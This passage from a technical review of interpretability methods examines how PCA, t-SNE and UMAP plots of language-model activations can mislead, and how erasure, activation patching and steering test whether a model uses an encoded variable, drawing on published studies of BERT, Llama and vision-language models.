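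### Smooth curves from random steps

Some plots follow a single prompt through the model, with one point per layer. These plots often show a smooth curve, but PCA also produces a smooth curve from a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) explains why.

Let $x_t$ be the position after *t* of *n* steps, each of length 1. If the number of dimensions is much larger than *n*, random steps are almost perpendicular to each other, so the product of two positions just counts the steps they share:

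$$x_s \cdot x_t \approx \min(s, t)$$

This holds for nearly every random walk, so nearly every random walk gives the same plot. The matrix of these products, after centring, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to a constant factor. For large *n*, they are approximately $n^2/(\pi^2 k^2)$. Because the sum of $1/k^2$ over all *k* is π²/6, the eigenvalues add up to *n*²/6, and the explained variance of component *k* is

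$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component of a high-dimensional random walk explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. At step *t* of *n*, the position along component *k* is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. If *c* is the cosine for the first component, the second is proportional to $2c^2 - 1$, so plotting them against each other gives a parabola. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked this with a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match.

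A prompt's path through LLaMA-7B has 32 steps, one per layer, in 4,096 dimensions. If these steps were unrelated and equally large, the first component would change steadily with depth, and the second would turn back halfway. A researcher might mistake the second component for a process that is most active in the middle layers. Plots of many prompts at a single layer don't have this problem, because the prompts are not steps in a sequence.

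Real layers do more than add random vectors. If all updates share a direction, the first component follows it and the others still behave as in a random walk. Layers can also remove what earlier layers added. If each step removed a fraction α of the current vector, a path starting near the origin would stop resembling a random walk after about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps. That is about 5 steps for α = 0.1 and about 50 for α = 0.01, which is more than the number of layers in LLaMA-7B.

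Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, plotted such paths for Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the last token's residual stream twice in each of the 32 layers for 1,000 texts and fitted one PCA to all these vectors. The texts followed similar curved paths. Independent random walks would go in different directions, so this similarity suggests that the layers make many of the same updates whatever the text. But the common path could curve because these shared updates are unrelated to one another, so the curve alone isn't evidence of a particular computation.

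Fernando and Guitchounts also have evidence that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. They moved the activations to other points in the plot and ran the rest of the model. Paths that they moved in the middle layers tended to return towards the original path, which a random walk wouldn't do. However, they built each new activation from just two components plus the average, which removes all other information from the text, so the model may respond differently to more realistic changes.

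### A good fit on familiar inputs

Even a projection that keeps everything the model needs for one set of prompts may fail on another. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) by replacing models' real vectors with simplified ones and running the models. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to use attention to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Attention gives every token a query and a key, and puts the most weight on the tokens whose keys match the current query.

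The researchers collected queries and keys from the second layer for 1,000 training strings. They simplified these vectors either by projecting them onto a few leading directions with singular value decomposition, the calculation commonly used for PCA, or by using k-means to replace each one with its nearest cluster centre.

With four dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Simplifying by clustering had the same problem. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, the original got about 75% right, and a simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest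 that the simplified vectors kept coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer ones needed for unfamiliar strings.

A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When the researchers gave all attention to the single best-matching key, the simplified model agreed with the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original.

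They then trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java code. Reducing the dimensions of the queries and keys in one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. It did not change more predictions in Java code with deeper nesting. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement with the original predictions on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to copy repeated text, which requires precise matches.

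These models are small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They think fitting the projection to a wider range of inputs could help in some cases, though weakly represented features might still be lost. Components fitted to law and cooking questions may likewise leave out a direction that varies only when a prompt asks for a translation, even if they explain 95% of the variance, because that figure covers only the prompts used to compute it.

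### Checking a plot

A researcher can find many of these problems by changing how the plot is made. It helps to know whether the software centred the activations, because without centring, PCA uses $\Sigma + mm^\top$ in place of $\Sigma$, and the first component tends to point towards the average activation $m$. XLNet's coordinate with an average of 180 would then account for about 99% of the total even if it never changed. The study from ICLR Blogposts left out centring to keep the origin in place, which is reasonable, but the resulting shares are not shares of variance.

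Repeating the plot with different scaling shows whether a few large values produced the pattern. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In their tests, this brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity. When a plot combines several layers, scaling each activation to length 1 prevents later layers, whose activations are usually larger, from dominating. But no scaling is neutral, and standardising enlarges coordinates that barely vary, which may contain only noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that ignoring variance altogether would introduce another bias. For example, in their two-question network, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer must be irrelevant to the output.

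Later components are also worth plotting. In the bracket models, the third component showed whether the nesting depth was odd or even. But plotting six components in pairs at each of 32 layers gives 480 plots, and some will separate the prompts by chance. A researcher who picks the best plot should confirm the pattern on prompts not used to choose it, as when picking the best layer for a probe.

To get a baseline for the explained variance, a researcher can shuffle each coordinate separately among the prompts and run PCA again. Shuffling keeps each coordinate's variance but destroys its relation to the others. If the first component explains just as much after shuffling, it probably reflects one large coordinate or only noise. For a path through the layers, a better control keeps the length of each layer's update, draws its direction at random, and adds the updates up again. Shuffling the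 points would destroy the accumulation of updates that produces the curve. If the random path looks like the real one, the real path's shape is no evidence about what the layers do.

None of these checks can show that a variable is absent. To test for that, the researcher should train a probe on all *d* dimensions and compare it with probes trained on the first two, four or ten components. If a probe for topic performs at chance on two components but reaches 92% accuracy on all *d* dimensions, topic is missing from the plot but not from the layer. If the full probe also fails, the layer may still encode topic in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

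## Can clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP plot be trusted?

A principal component plot shows only two directions. The two most common nonlinear methods, *t-SNE* and *UMAP*, instead place the prompts on a flat map so that prompts with similar activations end up near each other. These maps often show distinct clusters. If law and cooking prompts form separate clusters, this is evidence that law prompts mostly have other law prompts as their nearest neighbours, but not that the layer keeps the two topics far apart.

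### How t-SNE turns distances into a map

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the method. For each prompt *i*, t-SNE first turns the distances to all other prompts into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp\left(-\lVert h_i - h_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

Nearby prompts get most of the probability. The researcher sets the *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of neighbours each prompt should have. The algorithm adjusts each width $\sigma_i$ until $2^{H_i}$ equals the perplexity, where $H_i$ is the entropy of prompt *i*'s probabilities in bits. If 30 neighbours shared the probability equally, the perplexity would be 30. The perplexity must be smaller than the number of prompts, so the common default of 30 wouldn't work for the twelve law and cooking prompts.

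Next, t-SNE combines the two probabilities for each pair into $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2N$, so that all pairs together sum to 1. It also computes a similarity for each pair from their positions *z* on the map:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l} (1 + \lVert z_k - z_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This function comes from Student's *t*-distribution, which gives the method its name. It has a *heavy tail*, so it falls off much more slowly with distance than the exponential does. In 4,096 dimensions, thousands of prompts can all be equally far from each other, but on a flat map at most three can. The heavy tail reduces crowding in the middle of the map by letting moderately distant prompts move much further apart.

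Finally, t-SNE moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of similarities differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Close neighbours that lie far apart on the map add a lot to this sum, while pairs with $p_{ij}$ near zero add almost nothing directly. The points usually start at random positions, and different starts can lead to different maps. At each step, neighbours attract each other and all pairs repel each other, until small moves can't improve the arrangement. For the first 250 steps, standard software multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by about 12. This *early exaggeration* pulls neighbours into tight clumps with empty space between them.

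### What UMAP does differently

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, start from a graph that connects each prompt only to its *k* nearest neighbours. The strength of a connection is

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - r_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two prompts and $r_i$ is the distance from prompt *i* to its nearest neighbour. The algorithm sets $\sigma_i$ so that each prompt's connections sum to $\log_2 k$. It then merges the two directions into a single strength, $w_{ij} + w_{ji} - w_{ij}w_{ji}$.

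On the map, the corresponding similarity is $1/(1 + a\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^{2b})$. UMAP compares the two similarities with a cross-entropy, in which one term penalizes neighbours that end up far apart and the other penalizes non-neighbours that end up close together. To save time, the software pushes each point away from only a random sample of the others. It also starts from a layout that it computes from the graph instead of random positions.

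The constants *a* and *b* depend on the min-dist setting, which controls how tightly points can pack on the map. McInnes and colleagues call this setting "essentially aesthetic". The number of neighbours, *k*, matters more. When they mapped points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, small values of *k* produced structure that came only from chance in the sampling.

### Sizes, distances and gaps

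The size of an island is a poor guide to how widely its prompts are scattered. Suppose cooking prompts are scattered ten times as widely as law prompts, in the same pattern, and the two groups are far apart. t-SNE then gives each cooking prompt a width $\sigma_i$ ten times that of the matching law prompt, which cancels the difference. The neighbour probabilities are the same in both groups, so t-SNE draws islands of about the same size.

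Distances between clusters are no more reliable. With a width of 1, a prompt 10 units away gets a weight of $e^{-50}$ and a prompt 20 units away gets $e^{-200}$. Both are practically zero, so the data hardly affect how far apart two distant groups end up on the map. That distance depends largely on the starting positions and the repulsion between points.

The heavy tail widens the gaps. If we ignore the sums in the denominators, a pair one width apart has a similarity of 0.61, which corresponds to a distance of 0.8 in the map. A pair three widths apart has a similarity of 0.011, which corresponds to a distance of 9.4, so a threefold difference in distance becomes nearly twelvefold in the map.

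In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) measured such distortions in a field that relies heavily on these maps. Their data recorded gene activity in individual cells. For each cell type, they ranked the other types by distance, both on the map and in the full data. The correlation between the two rankings was at most 0.4, and some rankings were reversed.

The settings also change the plot. An article in Distill used t-SNE to plot two widely separated clusters at five values of one setting, perplexity. Both clusters appeared at values between 5 and 50, the range van der Maaten and Hinton suggest, but their shapes varied a lot. At a perplexity of 2, small local variations dominated the plot, and at 100 the clusters merged.

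### Well-separated groups do appear

For data with clear enough clusters, there is a proof that t-SNE draws them as clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analysed the early-exaggeration phase. Their main assumption concerns each pair of prompts in a cluster of *m*:

$$p_{ij} \ge \frac{1}{10\,N m}$$

If a prompt divided its neighbour probability equally among the members of its cluster, $p_{ij}$ would be about 1/*Nm*, so the assumption requires every pair to get at least a tenth of an equal share. The points also have to start close together, and the exaggeration factor α and the step size *s* have to suit the data. The cluster's diameter on the map then shrinks exponentially until it is at most

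$$c \cdot s \left(\alpha \sum_{j \text{ in other clusters}} p_{ij} + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

for some constant *c*. If the prompts have almost no neighbours in other clusters, the sum is close to zero and the cluster contracts to a tiny ball. Two clusters could still land on the same spot, but this is extremely unlikely with a random start.

Linderman and Steinerberger conclude that if clustered data produce *k* clusters on the map under suitable settings, the data contain *k* clusters. The theorem assumes the clusters that a researcher usually wants to discover, so it does not apply to unclustered data. In their experiments, when they mapped unclustered points along a simple line, the random starting positions tangled the line, and the standard software could not untangle it. The same could happen with a continuous variable such as prompt length.

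### Weak and strong clusters can give the same map

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a map can't show how strong the clusters in the data are. The reason is simple. If we add the same constant *C* to every squared distance, each exponential in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ is multiplied by

$$\exp\left(-C / 2\sigma_i^2\right)$$

This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities and the quantity that t-SNE minimises stay the same, so the algorithm produces the same map from the same starting positions.

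Suppose that all squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters. The silhouette score, which compares the unsquared distances, is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Adding *C* = 100 to every squared distance makes them 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score drops to 0.04, but the map stays the same. The data would change this way if each prompt moved by $\sqrt{C/2}$ along an extra axis of its own, because this adds exactly *C* to every squared distance.

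t-SNE also ignores changes of scale, so Bergam and colleagues can combine one with this shift to reduce the silhouette score of any clustered data set to any smaller positive value without changing the possible maps. They made a weakly clustered copy of a data set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. Distances within the copy's clusters were nearly equal to distances between them, but its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

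The copy keeps the order of the distances, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours in the same order as before. A researcher can therefore conclude from the map that cells of one type tend to be each other's neighbours in both data sets, but not that the types are far apart.

A related theorem covers the opposite failure, in which nearly identical data give different maps. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, there are two data sets, one for each map, whose corresponding distances differ by as little as you like. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all equally far from each other and changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and t-SNE produced strikingly different pictures depending on the changes. They designed the changes to produce particular pictures, which random changes would not do. But distances in high-dimensional data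 are often nearly equal, so small differences can greatly affect the map.

t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which can also be useful. Independent noise on thousands of axes adds nearly the same amount to each squared distance, so t-SNE largely removes its effect. When Bergam and colleagues raised the number of dimensions in data with two groups from 250 to 4,000, the distances became more alike, but the map still showed both groups.

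Researchers often reduce the data with PCA before running t-SNE. The constant then no longer cancels exactly, but Bergam and colleagues still got similar maps from data with very different cluster strengths. UMAP has a similar weakness because its formula uses only the difference $d_{ij} - r_i$. Adding a constant to every *unsquared* distance therefore changes nothing, provided no two points coincide. UMAP produced much the same map for the blood cells and their weakly clustered copy, except that the islands were in different places.

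### One point too many, and outliers that vanish

A single extra point can destroy the clusters on a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups clearly. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while a PCA plot hardly changed.

In high dimensions, the squared distance from a typical point to the average is only about half the squared distance between two typical points. The point added at the average therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and took much of the probability that had held the groups together. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. A single added point changed UMAP's clusters less, though several could still change them considerably. Anyone who adds the average activation to mark the centre of a map makes the same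 change by accident.

Outliers cause the opposite problem, because t-SNE pulls them towards the other points. Each prompt's neighbour probabilities sum to 1 however remote it is, so even an extreme outlier attracts some other points. Bergam and colleagues proved that for large data sets, the gap between one point and the rest of the map can't exceed about 3.27 times the diameter of the rest, as long as that diameter is at least 1. In practice, they seldom saw gaps above 0.2 times the diameter. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. UMAP tends to put outliers even deeper inside clusters, because its formula gives every prompt a full-strength connection to its nearest neighbour, however far away that neighbour is.

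They also tested both effects on text, using vectors from the language model RoBERTa for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 artificial points between the groups could halve the map's silhouette score for the topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers didn't damage the topic clusters, because t-SNE placed the outliers inside them. A map of prompts could hide corrupted or otherwise unusual activations in the same way.

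### Clusters that never appear

In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found five data sets in which most neighbours belonged to the same cluster, but t-SNE showed no clear clusters. Three of the maps broke into many small pieces, and the other two looked like a ball and a tangle of hair. On the three smallest data sets, Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150, but none revealed the main clusters.

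Other optimisation algorithms usually found t-SNE maps with a lower Kullback–Leibler divergence, but these didn't show the clusters either. Stochastic Cluster Embedding, a different method, showed the clusters clearly even though its maps had a *higher* divergence, so the problem lies in what t-SNE minimises. These data sets had at least 58,000 points, far more than most collections of prompts, so such failures may be less common in smaller studies.

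Yang and colleagues also checked the assumption behind Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem. With a perplexity of 30, it failed for 48% of the pairs within clusters in a standard set of handwritten digits, and for 92% in an artificial set with two crescent-shaped clusters. In a large cluster, t-SNE assigns most of a prompt's probability to a few dozen neighbours, so distant members of the same cluster often get almost none. Such maps can still be right without the theorem's guarantee, since the assumption also failed for the digits that Linderman and Steinerberger had mapped successfully.

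A variable can also be missing from the map even when a linear probe can decode it. In the earlier 4,096-axis example, a linear probe can read topic well. Yet among 1,000 prompts from that example, only about 53% of a prompt's 30 nearest neighbours would share its topic, compared with 50% by chance. A map made from these neighbours would mix law and cooking prompts almost completely.

### Are the maps worth drawing?

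Chari and Pachter argue that the distortions make t-SNE and UMAP counter-productive even for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the full data. The two lists typically shared fewer than 14 cells, with an average Jaccard distance above 70%. They also trained a neural network, Picasso, to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. Its maps preserved the distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

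Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that it measures only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP were never meant to preserve. They predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the map. The prediction was correct for more than 90% of cells with t-SNE and UMAP, but for less than 62% with the elephant or a two-component PCA plot. But on every map, fewer than 40% of the nearest neighbours were also nearest neighbours in the full data. So a cell's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map are usually of the same type as the cell, but most are not its closest neighbours in the full data.

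This convincingly answers the claim that the maps are as arbitrary as an elephant-shaped plot, but it is less convincing as evidence that they show how separate the types are. Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the full data. They suggest that distances in high dimensions are a poor guide to the clusters, but the increase could also be the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues describe. Many of the cell types were also defined by clustering, which favours methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated data with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated them. But this simulation contained real types, so it couldn't show whether the maps would also show types that don't exist.

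Both sides accept that the maps distort distances, and both advise against using map coordinates for further calculations. Wu and Varshney go against this advice by running k-means on t-SNE output. The two sides disagree about whether a map is a good place to look for ideas. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), whose contributors include Kobak and McInnes, defends this use with examples. In one, a map of scientific abstracts revealed clusters of retracted papers that nobody had been looking for. A discovery like this doesn't depend on the map's distances, because anyone can check afterwards whether the papers were retracted.

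*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 papers on tools for exploring data visually. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Many used the maps to judge distances between clusters, their density or the separation of known classes. Jeon and colleagues consider both methods unsuitable for these tasks. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of projection method. The review doesn't cover interpretability research, so the rates there could differ.

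Jeon and colleagues consider both methods suitable for finding outliers, which seems to conflict with the results of Bergam and colleagues. This is partly because the two groups mean different things by an outlier. Jeon and colleagues count deciding whether a point belongs to a cluster as part of finding outliers, and they cite a user study in which people did this well with t-SNE and UMAP. The study doesn't show that a map can reveal how extreme an outlier is, and the fraud example suggests that a map may hide outliers altogether.

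Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use such maps. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated clusters. Anyone who does this and publishes only the best map has selected for well-separated clusters, when the map is supposed to test whether the data has them.

### Checking a map of activations

Most of these problems are manageable if the researcher treats the map as a source of hypotheses and plans the checks before drawing it. For 2,000 prompts at one layer, the procedure could look like this:

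1. **Set some prompts aside.** Keep half of them out of the map, with all versions of a question in the same half.
2. **Choose the colours.** List the variables that will colour the points, such as topic, format and length, before seeing the map. With twenty variables to try, one of them may well seem to match an island by chance.
3. **Draw several maps.** Use, say, five seeds at each of the perplexities 10, 30 and 100, and keep all fifteen maps. If the software computes its starting layout from the data, a new seed may change little, so some runs should start from random positions.
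4. **Draw maps of shuffled data.** Shuffle each coordinate separately among the prompts, and run the same settings again.
5. **Measure every grouping in the full space.** Use the prompts from step 1, and use their activations instead of their positions on a map.

An island is worth pursuing if largely the same prompts stay together across the maps and the shuffled data don't produce similar islands. The shuffled data need newly fitted maps. When Chari and Pachter placed evenly distributed random points on a UMAP map already fitted to real cells, the points took on a structure like that of the cells. Agreement between many maps isn't enough on its own, because Bergam and colleagues' weakly clustered copy would look as consistent across maps as the original.

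Step 5 is necessary because the map's islands are formed from the neighbours of the prompts plotted on it, so those prompts will tend to have neighbours in their own island even if the island arose by chance. Clustering the same prompts in the full space is not a fully independent check either. Chari and Pachter note that common software for cell data uses the same neighbour graph for both the clustering and the map.

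To test a gap between two islands, the researcher can compute the average activation of each island, draw a line through the two averages in the full space, and project the reserved prompts onto it. Two humps in the projected values with a dip between them are evidence of separate groups, and the distance between the humps, relative to their width, measures the separation that the map can't show. A single hump suggests that the map has split a continuous cloud or exaggerated a small difference. However, two overlapping groups can also produce a single hump. Two equally large, normally distributed groups do so when their averages are less than two standard deviations apart.

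## Does the model use the variable that a layer encodes?

The difference between two groups of activations may have no effect on what the model writes, even when the groups are clearly separate. Researchers test this by changing the activations and comparing the output with that of an unchanged run.

### Erasing, swapping and adding

Suppose a researcher has found a direction for format at some layer, for example by difference of means. Let *v* be this direction, scaled to length 1. The position of an activation *h* along it is $v \cdot h$. In the twelve-prompt example, $v \cdot h$ is +5 for multiple-choice prompts and −5 for free-form ones.

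*Erasure* removes whatever distinguishes the prompts along *v*:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Every prompt now sits at 0 along *v* and keeps its position in all perpendicular directions. If the model then stops answering multiple-choice questions with a letter, it probably needed information along this direction. If the answers don't change, the model either didn't use the direction or could get the format from elsewhere.

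Erasing a single direction may not remove all the information about a variable. In the earlier example, one coordinate contains the format signal plus noise and another contains the same noise alone, so logistic regression uses the difference between them. Erasing that difference leaves their sum, which contains the format signal plus twice the noise. A second probe can therefore still beat chance, and the researcher has to erase its direction too.

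*Swapping*, usually called activation patching, uses two prompts that differ in one variable:

1. Run the model on the multiple-choice version of "What makes a contract void?" and save the activation at one layer and token.
2. Run it on the free-form version, and put the saved activation in the same place.
3. Let the model finish its answer.

If the model now answers with a letter, the difference between the two activations was enough to change the form of the answer. But a full swap transfers everything that differs at this token, including any trace of the prompt's length. To move only the format, the researcher can swap the positions along *v*. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write this for prompts *A* and *B* as

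$$h_B' = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v, \qquad p = v \cdot h$$

Here the free-form prompt moves from −5 to +5. Setting $p_A$ to 0 gives the formula for erasure.

*Steering* adds the same vector to every activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With α = 10, a free-form prompt again ends up at +5. If its answer changes as expected, the direction *can* control the answer's format. This is weaker evidence about normal runs than a swap between real prompts, because the researcher chooses α and can push activations further than any prompt would.

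### Why random directions are a necessary control

Almost any large change to an activation can make the output worse, so a worse output alone doesn't show that the model used the format variable. The researcher also needs to measure how much worse the output gets after a change of the same size in a random direction.

The size matters because erasing one random direction barely changes an activation. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of the squared length, so erasing it moves the activation by about 1/64 of its length. If the format direction accounts for 4% of the squared length, erasing it moves the activation by a fifth of its length, about 13 times as far. For a fair comparison, the researcher should shift each activation by the same distance in both cases. As with shuffled labels, a *p*-value below 0.05 requires at least twenty random directions.

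Erasing a direction for some other variable is a stricter control. If erasing the topic direction disrupts the format of the answers as much as erasing the format direction does, the disruption isn't specific to the format direction.

### Erasing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues made an early systematic comparison between what probes can read and what a model uses. Ravichander and colleagues had found that same year that models encode linguistic properties even when a task doesn't require them.

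"Amnesic Probing" (Elazar et al., 2021) tested whether BERT uses six grammatical and other word properties to predict words. For each property, the researchers trained a linear classifier on BERT's activations, erased the directions it used, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until the classifier's accuracy was within about one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to output, and BERT was right 94% of the time without any erasure.

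| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasure | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
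| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing this information slightly improved the model's word prediction. Erasing part-of-speech information harmed prediction far more than erasing random directions did. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the harm from erasure (about 0.09), though six properties are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

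Damage increases with the number of directions erased, so comparisons between properties are unreliable without a control that erases the same number of random directions. For dependencies, Elazar and colleagues erased 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions. Erasing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage, so this experiment gives little evidence that BERT's word prediction relies on dependencies in particular. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the number of erased directions rose to 820, more than the activations have dimensions. Word accuracy was then 4.67% with either kind of erasure, because nothing useful remained.

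The experiment with hidden words also weakens the finding about phrase boundaries. Erasing information about where phrases start lowered word accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions. Erasing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess a word from its context. Even if accuracy had not dropped, the result would apply only to the last step, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers might have used phrase boundaries already.

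They also checked whether erasure had removed more than the intended property. They gave BERT the correct label for the erased property as an extra input and retrained the output step. Accuracy mostly recovered, except when the erased property was dependencies. But when the words were hidden, supplying their broad part of speech raised accuracy to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%, because the label is a clue to the missing word. Accuracy can therefore recover even if erasure also removed other information.

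Later studies have often used swapping. Makelov and colleagues list examples on gender bias, factual recall and arithmetic. They also describe work by Geiger and colleagues that uses gradient descent to search for the direction whose swap best produces a desired change in output.

### Writing style and sign-off names

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compared two variables that probes could read but that seemed to affect the output differently. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style had features that sociolinguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we" instead of "I". The other was more direct and had features associated with men's writing. They crossed these styles with a second variable by asking the model to sign off with a common woman's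 or man's name.

The names had no significant effect on the complexity of the responses, but the prompt style did. Job applications written in response to direct prompts required a reading level of about grade 13.7, compared with 13.2 to 13.4 for the other style. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and similar differences appeared in most of the models tested without names.

The researchers then probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. A linear probe identified the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. Both scores peaked at layer 5. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the model encodes both the name and the style, but only the style affects the response.

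However, the behavioural comparison and the probes seem to involve different models. According to a footnote, results come from GPT-4 unless otherwise specified, and the paper doesn't specify another model for the test with names. Names might affect Llama's responses but not GPT-4's. The lack of an effect on reading level and similar measures also doesn't rule out an effect on, say, the advice in the response.

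The shared peak at layer 5 also means little. The style probe scored 96.2% at layer 1 and stayed above 96% through the last layer, so its peak is barely higher than its scores at the other layers. Both probes scored about 50% on the token embeddings, which is surprising for probes that read averages over tokens, because the average embedding should already reveal words like "maybe". A probe on a final token that is identical in every prompt would score 50% there, so the layer profile may not show what the paper describes.

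Van Koevering and Field tested for a causal role by swapping activations between the two versions of each request and measuring how much the probabilities for the next token changed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 6.57 at layer 0 and still 5.44 at layer 22. These large values show that the swaps changed the output, but the divergence doesn't measure whether the output became more or less formal. The paper reports no random control and doesn't specify which tokens were swapped. If a researcher swaps all of them, the remaining layers compute exactly what they would have computed for the other prompt, so the divergence is the same at every layer and can't show where the model uses style.

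Most importantly, they swapped styles but never names, so their interventions can't support the contrast between the two. Steering along the style direction at layer 5 produced more hesitant text at one strength, which fits their account. At the same strength in the opposite direction, the output had formatting errors and stray place names, and at twice the strength it broke down into repeated words. They judged these outputs by reading them and didn't compare them with outputs from steering along random directions.

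A stronger test would use Llama throughout, swap names and styles separately, add random changes of equal size, and measure the formality of the complete responses.

### Turning one prompt's activations into another's

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave a model the same texts or images with two different questions. They tested how simple a transformation could turn the activations under the first question into those under the second. For example, they asked about the topic and then the emotion of 1,920 short stories, which covered every combination of eight topics and eight emotions.

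At each layer, the researchers fitted a single transformation to the last token's activations for some of the stories. They then ran the model on new stories with question *A*, replaced the last token's activation with its transformed version, and checked whether the model answered question *B*. They did this for three language models and three models that also process images.

The table shows the five kinds of transformation. *x* is an activation under question *A*, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activations under questions *A* and *B*. *Q* is a rotation or reflection, *c* a single scale factor, *D* a separate scale factor for each axis, *M* any matrix, and *g* a small neural network. The last two columns count successes among the published examples in which *A* asked whether an image contained people and *B* asked how many. A success means the model gave the same number as it did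 when the researchers inserted the real activation from question *B*.

| Transformation | Formula | LLaVA-OneVision, 7 images | Qwen3-VL, 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | $x - \mu_A + \mu_B$ | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation, one scale | $\mu_B + c(x - \mu_A)Q$ | 6 | 2 |
| Rotation, separate scales | $\mu_B + (x - \mu_A)QD$ | 6 | 3 |
| Affine | $\mu_B + (x - \mu_A)M$ | 7 | 5 |
| Nonlinear | $\mu_B + g(x - \mu_A)$ | 7 | 5 |

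This selection is too small to give reliable success rates, but it agrees with the overall results. Translation alone changed behaviour substantially, and each more flexible transformation brought the answers closer to those produced with *B*'s real activations. Translation also explained the largest share of the change in activations between the two questions.

Translation adds the same vector to every activation, so the distances between activations don't change. It can't pull images with the same number of people into tighter clusters, and the silhouette score for the number of people stays the same. Even so, LLaVA-OneVision started to give the correct number for some images after translation. A model can thus begin to answer a different question without its activations at that layer forming new clusters for the answer.

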